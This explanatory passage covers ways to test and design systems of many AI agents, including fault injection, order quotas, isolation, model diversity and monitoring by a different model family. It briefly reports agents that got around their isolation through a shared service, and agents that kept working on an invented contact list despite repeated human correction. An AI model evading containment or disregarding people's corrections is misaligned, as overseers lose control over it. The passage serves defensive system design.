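A pilot can miss failures that depend on scale. For example, ten purchasing agents that order 500 boxes a day in total can't overload a supplier with 1,000 to spare. Testers could keep capacity in proportion to the number of agents by making only 300 boxes a day available to the pilot from each supplier. Extra supervision during a pilot can also hide coordination problems that would appear when people watch less closely.

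Reid and colleagues suggest multiplying a simulated failure rate by a safety factor to allow for differences between the simulation and the real world. With a factor of 5, a simulated rate of 0.2% becomes 1%. Choosing the factor is a matter of judgement. No factor can account for a type of failure that the simulation leaves out, because its simulated rate is zero.

Fault injection means deliberately breaking something to see how the rest of the system responds. In their 2026 report, Reid and colleagues recommend corrupting messages, delaying replies and making some agents unavailable, then measuring whether the system contains the fault, makes it worse or recovers. The 2025 report gives an example in which an agent in a factory's supply chain misreads one figure in a forecast. The tester would add up the resulting cost of materials, overtime and shipping, and time how long a manager took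 to find the original mistake.

The pharmacy chain could plant a false note saying that supplier B had closed. If more than 20 agents switched to supplier A, one mistake would be enough to overload it. The chain could plant the note with one agent and then with all 200, which would help separate the effect of the note from that of agents copying one another.

For AI agents, most of this is advice. Reid and colleagues explain why staged testing and fault injection should reveal failures, but they don't measure how many failures these methods prevent.

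### Making the parts more independent

A designer can also change the system so that separate analysis becomes more accurate. If an order would take one supplier above 6,000 boxes a day, the pharmacy chain could send it to the other supplier instead. This would prevent an overload whether the agents had switched suppliers because of a discount, a false note or a fault in their model.

The quota would cost little in lost discounts, because the favoured supplier couldn't have delivered the extra boxes anyway. But the company would need a central system to count the orders, and an outdated limit could block useful ones. Slowing the agents down would delay urgent orders too.

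There is some evidence that such limits work. In Kohli's simulated market, capping the agents' combined trading and spreading out their trades both reduced market-wide selling. Real trading halts have a more mixed record. Reid and colleagues also cite Elinor Ostrom's research on human communities that preserved shared resources through monitoring, enforceable quotas and penalties that increased for repeated violations.

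Asking agents to show restraint is probably not enough. In simulations by Piatti and colleagues, language-model agents with neutral instructions usually exhausted a shared resource, such as a fishery, quickly even though they could have used it sustainably. When several companies share a resource, one company's restraint may leave more for the others. If a rival chain also bought from supplier A, the pharmacies' own quota might not prevent a shortage.

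Isolation stops failures from spreading by message. If the company turned off the shared notes, a mistake in one shop could no longer spread through them to the others. But the agents would also lose useful warnings and discoveries, and sharing information can help a group, as in Anthropic's bug-finding comparison. Isolation also wouldn't stop the agents from all responding to the same discount, and OpenAI's agents got around their isolation through a software service they all used.

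Ngo had earlier seen restricted communication as a possible advantage of using many agents. In *AGIs as collectives*, he suggested that developers could discourage detailed communication during training, and that collectives might be safer because developers could deploy them in more constrained ways. This argument is untested, but it suggests that dividing work among agents can sometimes reduce risk.

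A less drastic option is to make agents exchange fixed forms instead of free text. This makes missing information easier to spot, but the agents can still interpret the same form differently. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a buyer's agent orders 18 units of coffee for delivery on 03-07-2026, meaning 18 bags on 7 March, and the supplier's agent reads the order as 18 crates on 3 July.

Spare capacity helps with many kinds of failure, including some that nobody has thought of. If each supplier could deliver 10,000 boxes a day, either could serve all 200 shops, but together they would have twice the capacity the shops normally need. The company could instead keep four days' stock in each shop, which would tie up $400,000 but give staff ten days to deal with a daily shortfall of 20 boxes. Power grids provide good evidence that spare capacity works against single failures, because the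 N-1 criterion stops most equipment faults from becoming blackouts. Spare capacity is less reliable if people respond to it by taking more risks.

Using several models can reduce the number of agents that make the same mistake. Suppose the company divided the agents equally among five models, and a fault made all the agents on one model switch to supplier A. Only 20 of B's 100 customers would switch, and A could just manage to serve them. With two models, 50 would switch and A would be overloaded. But the company would have to pay to test and maintain five models, some of which might be worse at the job.

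Even five models might respond in the same way to a genuine discount, because buying from the cheaper supplier is usually sensible. Different models can also spread one another's mistakes. Reid and colleagues describe a case from AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies work together. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts, and another agent created an empty file for it. Four agents then spent more than eight hours each on the list, although people repeatedly told them it didn't exist. One case can't show how often this happens, but it shows that a mixture of models isn't always enough.

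A company can add some diversity more cheaply by monitoring the agents with a different model. Anderson recommends choosing one from a different model family, so that whatever makes the agents misbehave is less likely to affect the monitor. Yang's tests of AI judges suggest that this may help only a little, and that a fixed rule, such as the quota on orders, may share fewer of the agents' mistakes.

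Changing the system can make the joint analysis much smaller, though some is still needed. With a quota in place, the company can know that its 200 agents won't overload a supplier without predicting how they will respond to every discount. It can use assume-guarantee reasoning to analyse each agent on the assumption that the quota holds, and then test whether the quota system rejects the 6,001st box. Since every shop now depends on the quota system, the company also needs to test what happens when that system fails.
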